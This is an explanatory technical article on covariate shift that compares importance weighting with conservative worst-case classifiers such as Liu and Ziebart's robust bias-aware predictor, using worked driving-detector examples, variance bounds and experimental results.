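# Conservative prediction and importance weighting under large covariate shift

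## Covariate shift and two standards for judging a predictor

Covariate shift occurs when the inputs a predictive model receives in use differ from those it was trained on, while the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same. It is common when a model is trained on one population and used on another, as when a hospital adopts a diagnostic model that another hospital trained on younger patients. Importance weighting, the standard statistical remedy, counts some training examples more heavily than others so that the training data resemble the new inputs. Conservative methods instead make the model less confident, or have it decline to answer, where the training data offer little support. There is a safety argument for preferring conservative methods when the new inputs differ greatly from the old ones and mistakes are dangerous, but this choice reduces accuracy and depends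 on assumptions of its own.

A simple example comes from *How AI Handles Uncertainty*, the Future of Life Institute's interview with the computer scientist Brian Ziebart. Researchers train an image detector for a self-driving car on clean, well-lit pictures. As an illustration, it might recognise objects 80% of the time by day but only 40% on a rainy night. The detector may also be as confident at night as by day, in which case the car's other systems can't tell from its output that it has become less accurate.

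### Terms

Call the picture x and the label y, where y records whether there is a pedestrian in the frame. The source distribution is the one the labelled training pictures came from, here daytime driving. The target distribution is the one the detector meets in use, here rainy nights. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, a survey, define covariate shift by two conditions, under the name "individual selection bias":

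p_source(x) ≠ p_target(x), and p_source(y | x) = p_target(y | x).

Under covariate shift, the mix of pictures changes, but the probability that a given picture shows a pedestrian does not. The assumption that this probability stays the same can be false. If the same pale smudge is usually glare by day and usually a raincoat by night, the relation between picture and label has changed too, and the problem is no longer covariate shift.

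The weight of an input is w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x). Suppose the developers have 1,000 training pictures, of which 20 are dark and wet, while 60% of the pictures on the car's route are dark and wet. Each dark, wet training picture then has a weight of 0.60 / 0.02 = 30, and each of the others has a weight of 0.40 / 0.98, or about 0.41. The 20 dark, wet pictures therefore have 60% of the total weight. Overlap, the degree to which the source data cover the inputs that occur in the target, is poor here. If the developers had no dark, wet pictures, the denominator would be zero for those inputs and there would be no such pictures to weight.

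Training picks one relation from a family, such as all straight lines, and the model is well-specified if that family contains the true relation between inputs and labels. Log loss scores a probabilistic prediction by taking minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label. It is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. With two labels, a 50% prediction has a log loss of 1 bit whichever label is true. A prediction that gives one label 99% has a log loss of about 0.014 bits if that label is right and about 6.6 bits if it is wrong.

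### Three responses to a shift

An unweighted fit is ordinary training on the source data, with no correction for the shift. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that this is the best choice as the sample grows large, provided the model is well-specified. This is because the true relation is the best predictor for both day and night pictures, so a large enough sample of either leads to it. This guarantee does not hold for misspecified models. For example, the straight line that best fits the left half of a curve predicts the right half poorly, however many points on the left the analyst collects.

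Importance weighting is meant for that situation. It multiplies the loss on each source example by w(x), either during training or when estimating how well a finished model will do. The average loss on the target is the sum over inputs of p_target(x) times the loss at x. Since p_target(x) equals p_source(x) times w(x), the weighted average over the source is the same quantity, so the weighted loss is, as Liu and colleagues put it, an "unbiased estimator" of the loss on the target. Shimodaira proved that under misspecification w(x) is the optimal weight as the sample grows large. For moderate samples, the best weights lie between w(x) and no weighting, and Shimodaira gives a criterion for choosing them from the data. The gap between large samples and real ones matters because a few heavily weighted examples can decide the result.

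A conservative predictor becomes less certain, guards against a worst case or abstains where the source data give little support. The example closest to the weighting literature is a classifier from Liu and Ziebart (2014), in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, which assumes the worst about the labels wherever the source data don't determine them. Where the source has no examples, it gives every label the same probability. Shown a rainy-night picture unlike anything in its training set, a pedestrian detector built this way would report a 50% chance of a pedestrian, and the car could slow down. Liu and Ziebart object to both the unweighted fit and importance weighting because they make strong predictions "without sufficient supporting evidence". Weighting changes how much each existing example counts in the fit, but the fitted curve still extends into regions with no examples,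 where the probabilities come from the curve's shape.

### Average loss and confident errors

Whether that is a fault depends on how one judges a predictor. The usual standard in statistics, and the one importance weighting is meant to satisfy, is low average loss on the target distribution. Another standard is that a predictor should avoid confident errors where it has little evidence. A predictor can do well on either standard and badly on the other.

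Suppose the detector always answers the pedestrian question on rainy nights with 99% confidence and is right 80% of the time. Its accuracy is far better than a coin flip's, but its log loss is 0.8 × 0.014 + 0.2 × 6.64, or about 1.34 bits, which is worse than the coin flip's 1 bit. If the detector gave the same answers with 80% confidence, its accuracy would stay at 80% and its log loss would fall to 0.72 bits. Lowering confidence therefore does not reduce accuracy as long as the answers stay the same, but caution has drawbacks when it changes or withholds answers.

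Log loss penalizes confident errors, but it is still an average, so it does not combine the two standards into one. Suppose one target picture in a thousand belongs to a rare type that the detector always gets wrong at 99% confidence. Those errors add less than 0.007 bits to the average, even though each of those pictures may show a person in the road. The second standard is not enough on its own either, because a detector that reported 50% for every picture, day or night, would never make a confident error but would be useless.

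Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) combine the two in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of research problems about accidents in machine-learning systems. One of the problems is what happens when the training and test distributions differ. They ask that a model often perform well on the new distribution and that it "know" when it is performing badly, which need only mean that some reliable signal, such as a drop in reported confidence, accompanies the bad predictions. Ideally the model would then act conservatively or ask a human. In their examples of what can go wrong without such a signal, a classifier gives a wrong medical diagnosis with such high confidence that nobody flags the case for human inspection, and an agent in charge of a power grid wrongly concludes that one region is short of power and overloads the grid.

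The second half of this standard can sometimes be met when the first cannot. Amodei and colleagues discuss methods that estimate a model's error rate on new, unlabeled data. If the target is nothing like the source, accurate prediction may be impossible, but such a method still succeeds if it returns a large error estimate. These methods need assumptions too, for example that certain errors are independent.

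### Where the advice comes from

The case for caution under large shifts developed piecemeal over about 25 years, often through work on different questions. Shimodaira wrote for statisticians, with sample surveys and designed experiments in mind, and did not discuss safety. Liu and Ziebart argued that weighting is often very inaccurate on finite samples when the shift is large, and offered their classifier as a remedy, but they did not say when safety requires it. They called the classifier "not a panacea" because the weighted and unweighted classifiers predicted better on one of their four test datasets.

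The language of safety entered this research with a grant from the Future of Life Institute. In 2015 the institute announced awards of about $7 million to 37 research teams, funded by Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. The institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* includes Ziebart's summary of his project, which begins with the observation that "I don't know" is often a safe and appropriate answer. He wrote that existing methods tend to be overconfident, particularly when new questions differ substantially from past experience. He proposed asking for the worst case that still matches past observations. The technical abstract adds different penalties for different kinds of mistake, so that missing a pedestrian could count for more than braking at a shadow. The proposal contains both conditions of the later advice, a large shift and errors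 with serious consequences. But it was only a research plan, and Ziebart promised to analyse the benefits of pessimism without saying when to prefer it.

Others in the programme had similar ideas. Thomas Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, proposed systems that would first ensure their actions avoid unsafe outcomes "and only then maximize utility". This ordering is stricter than anything in Ziebart's summary, and it concerns the choice of actions. Percy Liang of Stanford, whose project appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness*, planned to train models that would suit any target distribution within a "safe" family, and to add run-time checks that would trigger a fallback when the assumptions failed.

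Two research agendas followed in 2016. Amodei and colleagues treat importance weighting as one option among several and note that the variance of the estimate can be very large or even infinite unless the two distributions are close. They are more worried by the covariate shift assumption, which they call untestable and a possible source of silent failures. That worry applies to any conservative method that makes the same assumption. They do not rank conservative predictors above weighted ones. In their summary, they wonder whether one family of methods, which makes assumptions about only some aspects of the data, might be limited to conservative predictions, and they count this as a drawback. They also do not think that asking a human fully solves the problem, since there may be no time to ask, and with complicated outputs it may be unclear what to ask.

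*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of highly capable AI, calls the problem inductive ambiguity identification. This means noticing the cases that the training data leave undetermined and asking a human about only those. The paper illustrates the problem with an old parable. An army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it does suspiciously well until someone notices that all the Soviet tanks were photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud. A rule about brightness fits the training pictures as well as a rule about tanks does. The goal is a classifier that would notice that the training data include no Soviet tanks on cloudy days and ask a human about such cases.

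They also hold the classifier to a stricter standard than average performance. They want a guarantee that after a certain period the system makes no significant mistakes, and they reject methods that are right 95% of the time because a single error could be too harmful. One approach they discuss keeps every hypothesis that still fits the data and answers only when all of them agree. It can achieve the guarantee under certain conditions, one of which is that some hypothesis in the set is correct, so this cautious approach also relies on the well-specified assumption.

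The most recent statement is Plaut (2026), in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda from the University of California, Berkeley. Plaut argues that developers should accept distribution shift as inevitable, try to detect it, and have the system act cautiously when they do. More varied training helps but cannot cover everything, and some situations stay ambiguous whatever the system learned. For example, a robot that learned to make coffee on uncluttered surfaces cannot tell whether breaking a vase would be good, bad or neutral. Constant human supervision would be too slow and take too many people. That leaves systems that ask for help when they are unsure, or take a safe fallback action such as doing nothing. Plaut concedes that even this may overwhelm the supervisors if there are enough systems, but argues that nobody should deploy agents in high-stakes work unless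 people can at least partly supervise them. The agenda is about how agents behave and does not compare weighted classifiers with conservative ones.

These works together suggest a rule that none of them states, which is that a conservative predictor is preferable to an importance-weighted one when the target differs greatly from the source and a confident error does much more harm than a hesitant or withheld answer. Evidence can count against this rule, since both conditions can be assessed. A large shift means poor overlap, which one can estimate from unlabelled pictures of the target, and the people deploying the system can try to estimate how much more harm an error does than a withheld answer. The rule would be wrong if, with both conditions met, weighted predictors made no more harmful errors than conservative ones. It would also be wrong if conservative predictors avoided errors only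 by withholding so many answers that the fallback did more harm than the errors would have done. For example, a car that slows to a crawl on every wet road at night is also a hazard. The rule gives no guidance where only one condition holds. A detector that sorts holiday photographs may face as large a shift as the car's, but a wrong guess there does almost no harm.

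## Importance weighting and why large shifts defeat it

Importance weighting gives the right answer on average, but under a large shift the answer from any one sample can be far from that average. The first half of this claim is the earlier point that the weighted loss is unbiased. In symbols, with L(x, y) for a model's loss on one example and E_source and E_target for averages over the two distributions,

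E_source[w(x) L(x, y)] = ∫ p_source(x) × [p_target(x) / p_source(x)] × E[L(x, y) | x] dx

= ∫ p_target(x) × E[L(x, y) | x] dx = E_target[L(x, y)].

The last step relies on the covariate shift assumption, and the result holds for any model fixed in advance.

The proof needs correct weights and overlap, meaning that the source density is above zero wherever the target density is. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, showed that if the target contains inputs the source never produces, the weighted loss is lower than the target loss for every classifier, because the weighted average leaves those inputs out. Their example is a grid of four squares, each holding points of a single class. The training data come from the two squares on the left, and the target covers all four. Every training point has a weight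 of 1/2, so the weighted fit is the same as an unweighted one. The classifier does well if the classes on the right match those on the left, row by row. The source data would be the same if the classes on the right were swapped, but the classifier's accuracy would then be 50%, no better than guessing.

### Variance and effective sample size

The source can cover every target input and still cover some of them too thinly to be useful. With n source examples, the variance of the weighted average is

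(E_source[w² L²] − E_target[L]²) / n.

If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the first term is at most E_source[w²], the mean squared weight. The weights average 1 over the source when overlap holds, so the mean squared weight is 1 without shift and larger with any shift.

The effective sample size expresses this as a number of examples. Suppose the losses on individual examples are independent and have the same variance v. An equally weighted average of k examples then has variance v/k, while a weighted average, with the weights scaled to sum to one, has variance v × Σw² / (Σw)². The effective sample size is the k that makes these variances equal, k = (Σw)² / Σw², which is close to n / E_source[w²] in large samples. The 1,000 training pictures in the driving example have an effective sample size of 55.

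A one-dimensional example makes it easier to see how fast the loss grows. Let the source be a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the target be the same distribution moved to mean m. The weight is w(x) = exp(mx − m²/2), and its square is exp(2mx − m²). The average of exp(2mx) over the source is exp(2m²), so the mean squared weight is exp(m²). For 10,000 source examples this gives:

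| Shift m | Mean squared weight | Effective sample size | Source examples above the target's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | about 3,700 | about 1,590 |
| 2 | 55 | 183 | about 230 |
| 3 | 8,103 | 1 | about 13 |

At m = 3, the developers would need about 81 million source examples to match the precision of 10,000 target examples. The effective sample size estimated from a real sample, (Σw)² / Σw², can also be too high. The mean squared weight comes mostly from inputs near x = 6, and a sample of 10,000 almost never contains such an input, so the formula typically gives a few dozen instead of about one.

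Small shifts in many inputs add up. If a model has 100 independent inputs and each one moves by 0.3, the mean squared weight is exp(100 × 0.09) = exp(9), the same as for a single input that moves by 3. Pictures and medical records have many more than 100 inputs, although these are not independent.

A change of spread can be worse than a change of mean. Let the target have mean 0 and variance s². The mean squared weight is then the integral of a constant times exp(−x²(1/s² − 1/2)), which equals 1 / (s√(2 − s²)) as long as s² is below 2. The 10,000 examples are worth about 8,700 at s² = 1.5 and about 4,400 at s² = 1.9. At s² = 2 the exponent reaches zero and the integral is infinite. From there on the weights have infinite variance, and so does the weighted loss unless the model's loss vanishes in the tails. If the target is narrower than the source, however, no weight exceeds 1/s.

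### Guarantees and failures with known weights

The standard analysis of how this affects learning comes from Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*. They assumed that the analyst knows the weights exactly, so the problems they found are not due to poor estimates. For a fixed model, a loss between 0 and 1 and weights no larger than M, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ

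target loss ≤ weighted loss + 2M log(1/δ) / (3n) + √(2 E_source[w²] log(1/δ) / n).

For a finite family of models, log(1/δ) becomes log(number of models / δ), and the bound holds for whichever model training produces. In the driving example, M is 30, n is 1,000 and the mean squared weight is about 18. At 95% confidence, the two extra terms are 0.06 and 0.33, so a detector with a weighted error rate of 5% could have a target error rate of up to 44%. With no shift, the same formula gives a maximum gap of 0.08.

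A better proof can't remove this dependence on the mean squared weight, because Cortes and colleagues also proved a lower bound for families that include a model that is wrong everywhere. Under a mild condition on the weights, there is a small fixed probability that the weighted loss of at least one model in the family differs from its target loss by at least √((E_source[w²] − 1) / (4n)).

Both results assume that the weights are bounded, which is often false. Shalizi (2012), in *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"*, gives the example of two normal distributions with the same variance and means of 0 and 0.05. They are almost indistinguishable, yet the weight grows without limit as x increases, and he calls the assumption "so incredibly restrictive as to be useless". The enormous weights occur only at inputs that are very rare under both distributions, and the mean squared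 weight is 1.0025. Cortes and colleagues showed that a finite mean squared weight is enough for a guarantee, although the gap then shrinks more slowly, as n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2), ignoring logarithmic factors.

The paper tested this on a two-dimensional problem in which source and target are both mixtures of two normal distributions with partly different centres. The learner had to choose a straight boundary, and the results were averaged over 40 runs. When the source's standard deviation was 0.75 times the target's, just above the 0.71 at which the mean squared weight becomes infinite, the error fell fairly quickly as the training set grew. When the ratio was 0.3, the error stayed close to 50% even with 5,000 training points and varied widely between runs.

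In another of their examples, the source and target have the same mean, but the target's standard deviation is 10 times larger. Even though the source produces points on both sides of the mean, the most extreme point in a sample of n has a weight of the order of n to the power 0.99, which is nearly as much as the expected total for the whole sample, so a few such points determine which model the learner picks.

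### Estimating the weights

In practice the weights are unknown, so developers estimate them from unlabelled inputs from both distributions. They could estimate the two densities separately and take their ratio, but density estimation is very hard with many input variables. Shalizi points out that the weight function is a probability density relative to the source, so estimating it directly is no easier in principle.

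Most methods estimate the ratio directly. Kernel mean matching maps every input to a long list of features, then chooses weights between 0 and some limit B that bring the weighted average of the source features as close as possible to the average of the target features. *Robust Importance Weighting for Covariate Shift* (Lam, Li and Prusty, 2020) describes this method and proposes an improvement. Other methods choose a family of functions and fit the ratio by minimising a measure of distance between the reweighted source and the target.

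Another approach is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the training set has equal numbers of each and the classifier gives an input probability q of coming from the target, the estimated weight is q / (1 − q). Any good classifier will do, but the method is fragile where the source and target distributions overlap little. A probability of 97% gives a weight of 32 and 99% gives a weight of 99, so a two-point error in the classifier's output can triple the influence of a training example.

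Errors in the weights add bias to the existing variance. If the analyst uses an estimate ŵ in place of w, the weighted loss is wrong on average by E_source[(ŵ − w) L]. More labelled source examples don't reduce this bias, since it comes from the weights. Lam and colleagues also stress that accurate weight estimates would not remove the instability. If target examples concentrate where source examples are few, most weights shrink towards zero and the rest become huge, even when the analyst has an exact formula for them.

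### What the simple repairs give up

The usual response to a few huge weights is to shrink them. A developer can truncate the weights, replacing every weight above some cap with the cap, or raise them all to a power λ between 0 and 1, where λ = 1 is full weighting and λ = 0 is none. Either change makes the weighted loss steadier and biased. For the 1,000 driving pictures the exchange looks like this:

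| Weights | Share of total weight on dark, wet pictures | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 60% | 55 |
| Capped at 10 | 33% | 166 |
| Square root (λ = 1/2) | 15% | 541 |
| None | 2% | 1,000 |

Dark, wet pictures make up 60% of what the car encounters. The developers gain precision by fitting the detector to an easier route than the real one, and they do this by removing weight from the kind of picture they have least data on. In the normal example, raising the weights to the power λ gives exactly the weights for a target centred at λm instead of m, apart from a constant factor. At m = 3 and λ = 1/2, this raises the effective sample size from 1 to about 1,050, but the model is then fitted to a target centred at 1.5 instead of 3.

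This can still be worthwhile if the goal is low average loss, since a moderate bias may add less loss than an enormous variance. But the cap or power is hard to choose. Cross-validation scores each candidate on held-out examples, and estimating those scores for the target requires the full weights, so the choice is subject to the same noise the developer wanted to avoid.

Cortes and colleagues tried capping the weights on their two-dimensional problem at the milder ratio of 0.75. Capping made no difference until they capped the largest 1% of the weights, and then accuracy fell. They expected capping to help less when the large weights are correct than when they come from estimation error. They had more success grouping the examples by weight and giving each example its group's average weight. When they chose the number of groups by cross-validation, the error fell faster than with full weighting.

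Normalisation divides each weight by the sum of all the weights, so no weight can exceed one, but the estimate is no longer unbiased. Cortes and colleagues showed that when the mean squared weight is finite, normalised weights are very close to the original weights divided by the sample size n, so normalisation makes little difference in large samples. It does help when the target's mean is far enough from the source's that nearly every sample has only negligible weights. Without normalisation, the estimated probabilities of an event and its complement are then both close to zero. Normalisation makes them sum to one, but the largest weight in such a sample usually exceeds the sum of all the others, so the estimate depends mostly on a single example.

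### Doubly robust correction

A doubly robust method reduces what the weights have to do by first fitting an ordinary regression g(x) that predicts the label. To estimate the average label in the target, Lam and colleagues take the average of g over the unlabelled target inputs and add a correction from the source:

average of g(x) over target inputs + average of w(x) × (y − g(x)) over source examples.

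If g is accurate, the differences y − g(x) are small, so even large weights multiply only small numbers. If g is wrong but the weights are right, the correction removes the error on average. Lam and colleagues proved that, with weights from kernel mean matching and a suitably tuned regression, the combination converges at least as fast as the best rates known for either part alone. They assume the true weights are bounded, though they note the bound could be large.

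Lee and Ma (2025), in *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation*, derived the first guarantees of this kind for training a model on a finite sample. The main bias term in their bound is four times the product of the error in the estimated weights and the error in the preliminary regression. Halving either error halves the term, so one good estimate can make up for a poor one. With plain importance weighting, the error in the weights enters the bound without being multiplied by the regression error.

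Poor overlap affects this bound in two places. Lee and Ma assume the estimated weights are capped at C, and the sampling error terms grow in proportion to 1 + C. A low cap keeps those terms small but makes the estimated weights wrong. In the normal example at m = 3, the root mean squared weight is 90, so weights capped at 10 have a root mean squared error of at least 80. The preliminary regression would then have to be almost perfect for the product to be small. If the mean squared weight is infinite, any capped estimate has infinite mean squared error, and the bound is useless.

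Lee and Ma have a second result that does not involve this product. If the model is well-specified and has a fixed number of parameters, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, however poor the preliminary estimates are. But when the model is well-specified, the unweighted fit is already the best choice in large samples, by Shimodaira's result. Weighting is most needed when the model is misspecified, and this guarantee does not cover that case.

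### Methods from 2026

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, estimate weights that have no upper limit. They first estimate the ratio of the target density to the density of a mixture of source and target, in which the target has a share α. This ratio can't exceed 1/α, which makes it much easier to estimate. They truncate the estimate slightly below 1/α and convert it into an ordinary weight. They raise the truncation point as the sample grows, so the bias from truncation disappears in the limit.

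With enough unlabelled data, a regression that uses these estimated weights converges almost as fast as one that uses the true weights. If the ratio is only as smooth as the theory minimally requires, the number of unlabelled inputs must grow as the square of the number of labelled examples, so 10,000 labelled examples would need something like 100 million unlabelled ones. The method also requires the average of some power of the weight greater than 2 to be finite. For a target with mean 0 and variance s², this condition again fails at s² = 2. The method therefore removes most of the disadvantage of estimating the weights, but not the variance that the true weights cause.

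Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, reduce that variance. Much of the difference between source and target may be irrelevant to the label, as when a different make of camera photographs the same pedestrians. Ordinary weights depend on these differences too. The method learns a short summary of each input that keeps what matters for the label, estimates weights for the summaries, and then trains a weighted predictor on them. The weight of a summary is the average weight of the source inputs that share it, so the irrelevant variation averages out.

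Suppose that only one of the 100 inputs that each move by 0.3 affects the label. Weighting on that input alone gives a mean squared weight of exp(0.09), or about 1.09, and raises the effective sample size of 10,000 examples from about 1 to about 9,100. If the label depends on all 100 inputs, the effective sample size does not improve. The theory also requires upper and lower limits on the original weights, and a summary that loses no information about the label.

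Jiao and colleagues compared four variants on six datasets, and weighting on summaries had the highest accuracy on each. On a synthetic dataset called Moon, it reached 91.1%. With the same summaries, training without weights reached 84.8%, and adding ordinary weights reduced this to 81.6%. All these tests raised the estimated weights to a power below 1, so they don't show how the method performs with unmodified weights. The advantage also did not extend to networks already trained on a large image collection. With these networks, the method was less accurate than ordinary training on three of four groups of object photographs, by 10 to 17 percentage points.

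Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, address the choice of λ. They fit a linear model for each of 11 powers from 0 to 1 and average the fits in proportions chosen from the data. In large samples, the average predicts about as well as the best possible mixture of the 11 when the model is misspecified. When the model is well-specified, a stricter version of their criterion puts nearly all the weight on the unweighted fit. Their proofs, too, assume an upper limit on the weights.

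Their simulations show how much weighting can reduce the effective sample size. The source is a normal distribution in six dimensions, and the target is narrower and has a different mean. For the larger of their two shifts, the mean squared weight comes to about 11, so 50 source examples give an effective sample size below five for a model with seven coefficients. Unsurprisingly, the unweighted fit did well when the sample was small and the labels noisy. As the noise fell, bias mattered more and stronger weighting became more competitive.

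They also used records of births in the United States in 2016 to predict the birth weights of babies born there in 2024. They drew between 50 and 200 labelled records, repeated this 1,000 times, and measured how much each method's squared error exceeded that of the best method in each round. With 50 records, the average excess in squared kilograms was 0.0103 for the averaged model, 0.0112 for the unweighted fit and 0.0142 for both full and capped weighting. Full and capped weighting did worse than the unweighted fit at every sample size, although all the differences were tiny with 200 records. This is evidence that weighting can reduce accuracy in small samples, but it comes from only one dataset, in which no error was dangerous.

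### The limit that poor overlap sets

None of these methods removes the limit, and a small variation on the normal example shows that no method could. Suppose there are 10,000 source examples, the target is centred at 3, and two possible labelling rules agree when x is below 4 but give opposite labels above it. About 16% of target inputs are above 4, but only about three in 100,000 source inputs are, so there is a 73% chance that the training set contains none. In that case, both rules produce the same training data, and any method, weighted or not, must return the same predictor for both. Averaged over the two rules, that predictor will be wrong on at least half of the target inputs above 4.

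To do better, a developer needs information beyond the source labels. A well-specified model can provide it, because the labels below 4 then determine the curve above 4. The summaries of Jiao and colleagues can too, if inputs above 4 share a summary with inputs that the source covers. Labels from the target provide it most directly. Fang and colleagues split a small labelled target sample into examples that resemble the training data and examples that don't. They use the first group to estimate weights for the training data and add the second group to the training set. On the grid of four squares, where weighting had done no better than guessing, one labelled point in each square was enough for their classifier to learn the right pattern.

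## Predicting for the worst case over unknown labels

When two labelling rules fit the source data equally well but give different labels on the target data, a predictor can avoid committing to either. Liu and Ziebart's robust bias-aware classifier does this by treating prediction as a game. The predictor chooses a probability for each label to minimize the log loss on the target. An adversary then chooses the true label probabilities to maximize that loss, but its choice must agree with certain statistics of the source data.

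### The game and its solution

A statistic here is the source average of a feature f(x, y), a number calculated from an input and its label. Take the 1,000 driving pictures again, 20 of them dark and wet, and suppose that the developers have a simple cue for pedestrians, such as an upright shape in the frame. The cue agrees with the label in 950 of the pictures. If this 95% is the only statistic, the adversary can choose any agreement rates for ordinary pictures (a_day) and for dark, wet ones (a_night) that satisfy

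0.98 × a_day + 0.02 × a_night = 0.95.

The daytime rate must be 96.9% if the cue is always wrong at night and 94.9% if it is always right. The statistic therefore almost determines the daytime labels but leaves the night-time labels undetermined, although 60% of the target pictures are dark and wet.

With P for the predictor's probabilities, Q for the adversary's and c for the measured statistics, the game is

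min over P, max over Q, of E_target[ Σ_y Q(y | x) × (−log P(y | x)) ],

subject to E_source[ Σ_y Q(y | x) f(x, y) ] = c.

The loss is averaged over the target, while the constraint is averaged over the source. By a standard theorem about such games, the result is the same if the adversary moves first. A predictor that knows Q does best under log loss by setting P equal to Q, and its expected loss is then the entropy of Q, which measures how uncertain the labels are. The adversary therefore chooses the Q with the highest entropy on the target that matches the statistics measured on the source, and the predictor reports those probabilities.

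The formula for the predictions follows from this. Give each statistic a parameter, and collect the parameters in θ. At an input x, the entropy counts in proportion to p_target(x) and the constraint in proportion to p_source(x), so the quantity to maximise at x is

p_target(x) × entropy of P(· | x) + p_source(x) × Σ_y P(y | x) θ·f(x, y).

Setting the derivative to zero and dividing by p_target(x) gives

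P(y | x) = exp( [p_source(x) / p_target(x)] × θ·f(x, y) ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. This is ordinary logistic regression, except that the score θ·f is multiplied by source density over target density, the inverse of the importance weight.

With two labels, only the difference between their scores matters. If that difference is 4, the classifier gives the favoured label a probability of 98% when the ratio is 1, 73% when it is 0.25, 55% when it is 0.05 and 50% when it is 0. These figures are for fixed parameters, which training can change.

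In the driving example the ratio is 2.45 for ordinary pictures and 1/30 for dark, wet ones. Solving for the single parameter gives a classifier that trusts the cue with 96% confidence by day and 51% at night. Logistic regression without the ratio, fitted to the same statistic, trusts it with 95% confidence everywhere. Their average log losses on the target depend on how good the cue really is at night:

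| True agreement at night | Robust classifier | Unweighted fit |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.70 bits | 0.41 bits |
| 10% | 0.70 bits | 2.42 bits |

The robust classifier's loss is the same in both rows because multiplying a target average by the density ratio turns it into a source average. The labels then affect the loss only through the source statistics, which are fixed. This protection adds 0.29 bits of loss when the cue works at night.

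Training chooses θ to minimise the log loss on the target, but it needs no target labels because the same cancellation occurs in the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts θ. The gradient equals the measured source statistics minus the statistics that the current predictions imply for the source inputs. The algorithm starts with uniform predictions, calculates this difference, adjusts θ and repeats until the two sets of statistics match. The problem is convex, so the procedure can't get stuck at a poor solution. No example has a large weight in the gradient, although the density ratio still appears inside the predictions.

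### The guarantee and its conditions

*Shift-Pessimistic Active Learning Using Robust Bias-Aware Prediction* (Liu, Reyzin and Ziebart, 2015) proved that the classifier's log loss on the target is at most the average entropy of its predictions there. With two labels, the entropy can't exceed 1 bit, so the loss is no worse than a coin flip's. The entropy bound is more useful than the coin-flip bound because developers can calculate it from unlabelled target inputs. In the driving example, they would know before deployment that the loss is at most 0.70 bits.

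The proof assumes that the true label probabilities are among those the adversary may choose. Statistics from a finite sample have sampling error, so in practice the adversary only has to match them to within some margin. This amounts to penalising large parameters during training. If the covariate shift assumption holds and the margin covers the sampling error with 95% probability, the bound holds with at least 95% probability.

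The densities must also be right. Liu, Reyzin and Ziebart explain that if the estimated source density is too narrow, the classifier becomes too cautious away from the training examples, while if it is too broad, the guarantee is unlikely to hold. If the target density is wrong, the guarantee doesn't apply to the inputs the system receives. Suppose the developers wrongly believed that the car's route had as few dark, wet pictures as the training set. The ratio would be 1 everywhere, and the classifier would match the unweighted fit, with a possible loss of 2.42 bits. *Robust Classification under Covariate Shift with Application to Active Learning* (Liu, 2016), a short summary of the research programme, lists estimating this ratio as an open problem.

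Even with all conditions met, the bound limits only an average, so it still allows confident errors on rare inputs.

### Importance weighting as a special case

Liu and Ziebart showed that importance weighting is the same game with a stronger assumption. Suppose the developers assume that the weighted source statistics hold on the target:

E_target[ Σ_y Q(y | x) f(x, y) ] = average of w(x) f(x, y) over source examples.

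The entropy and the constraint are now both weighted by p_target(x), so the ratio cancels in the formula. The solution is the logistic regression that minimises the weighted log loss.

Suppose the cue is right in 18 of the 20 dark, wet pictures. The weighted agreement rate is then 92%, and the weighted fit assigns 92% probability to the label the cue indicates, by day and by night. If the cue were wrong in one more of those pictures, both figures would be 89%. The two methods differ in whether they treat 20 pictures as enough evidence of how the cue behaves on 60% of the route. If the pictures are representative, the weighted fit's loss is about 0.40 bits, compared with 0.70 for the robust classifier. With 2,000 such pictures, it would be hard to justify ignoring them.

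### The first experiments

Liu and Ziebart tested the classifier on four datasets from the University of California, Irvine (UCI) public repository. The tasks were to tell poisonous mushrooms from edible ones, acceptable cars from unacceptable ones, won games of tic-tac-toe from others, and nursery-school applications marked "not recommended" from the rest. For each dataset, they used randomly generated selection probabilities to draw 50 biased source samples, and they also drew unbiased target samples. They compared the robust classifier with weighted and unweighted logistic regression by average log loss.

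The robust classifier's loss was below the coin flip's 1 bit on all four datasets, by a statistically significant margin. The weighted and unweighted fits had losses significantly above 1 bit on Mushroom, Car and Tic-tac-toe. On Car, weighting gave the better predictions for some of the 50 samples but a much higher loss on many others. The weighted and unweighted fits beat the robust classifier only on Nursery, where, Liu and Ziebart explain, the patterns these models extrapolate tended to hold on the target.

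A model that always answered 50% would also have beaten weighting on three of these four datasets, so the result is stronger evidence against weighting than for the robust classifier. The comparison also depends on how heavily large parameters are penalised. A heavy enough penalty brings the loss of any of the three methods to exactly 1 bit, and without a heavy penalty the weighted and unweighted fits often had extremely high losses. Ordinary cross-validation can't find the best penalty without target labels. The robust classifier has a practical advantage here because it needed only a mild penalty, of a size suggested by the sampling error of the statistics.

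The robust classifier's uncertainty can also help developers decide which labels to collect. In active learning, the learner chooses the examples that people will label, often those it is least sure about. An overconfident learner can keep requesting labels near a boundary it has drawn wrongly and never request the ones that would reveal the mistake. Liu, Reyzin and Ziebart compared methods over the first 20 labels on four other UCI datasets. On two of them, the unweighted and weighted active learners had a higher log loss at every step than logistic regression trained on randomly chosen labels. The robust active learner had a log loss below 1 bit from the start and was at least comparable to the other methods throughout, with the highest accuracy at almost every step. On E. coli, however, ordinary extrapolation worked well, and after 20 randomly chosen labels the weighted and unweighted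 fits had overtaken the robust classifier trained on the same kind of sample.

### Too few features

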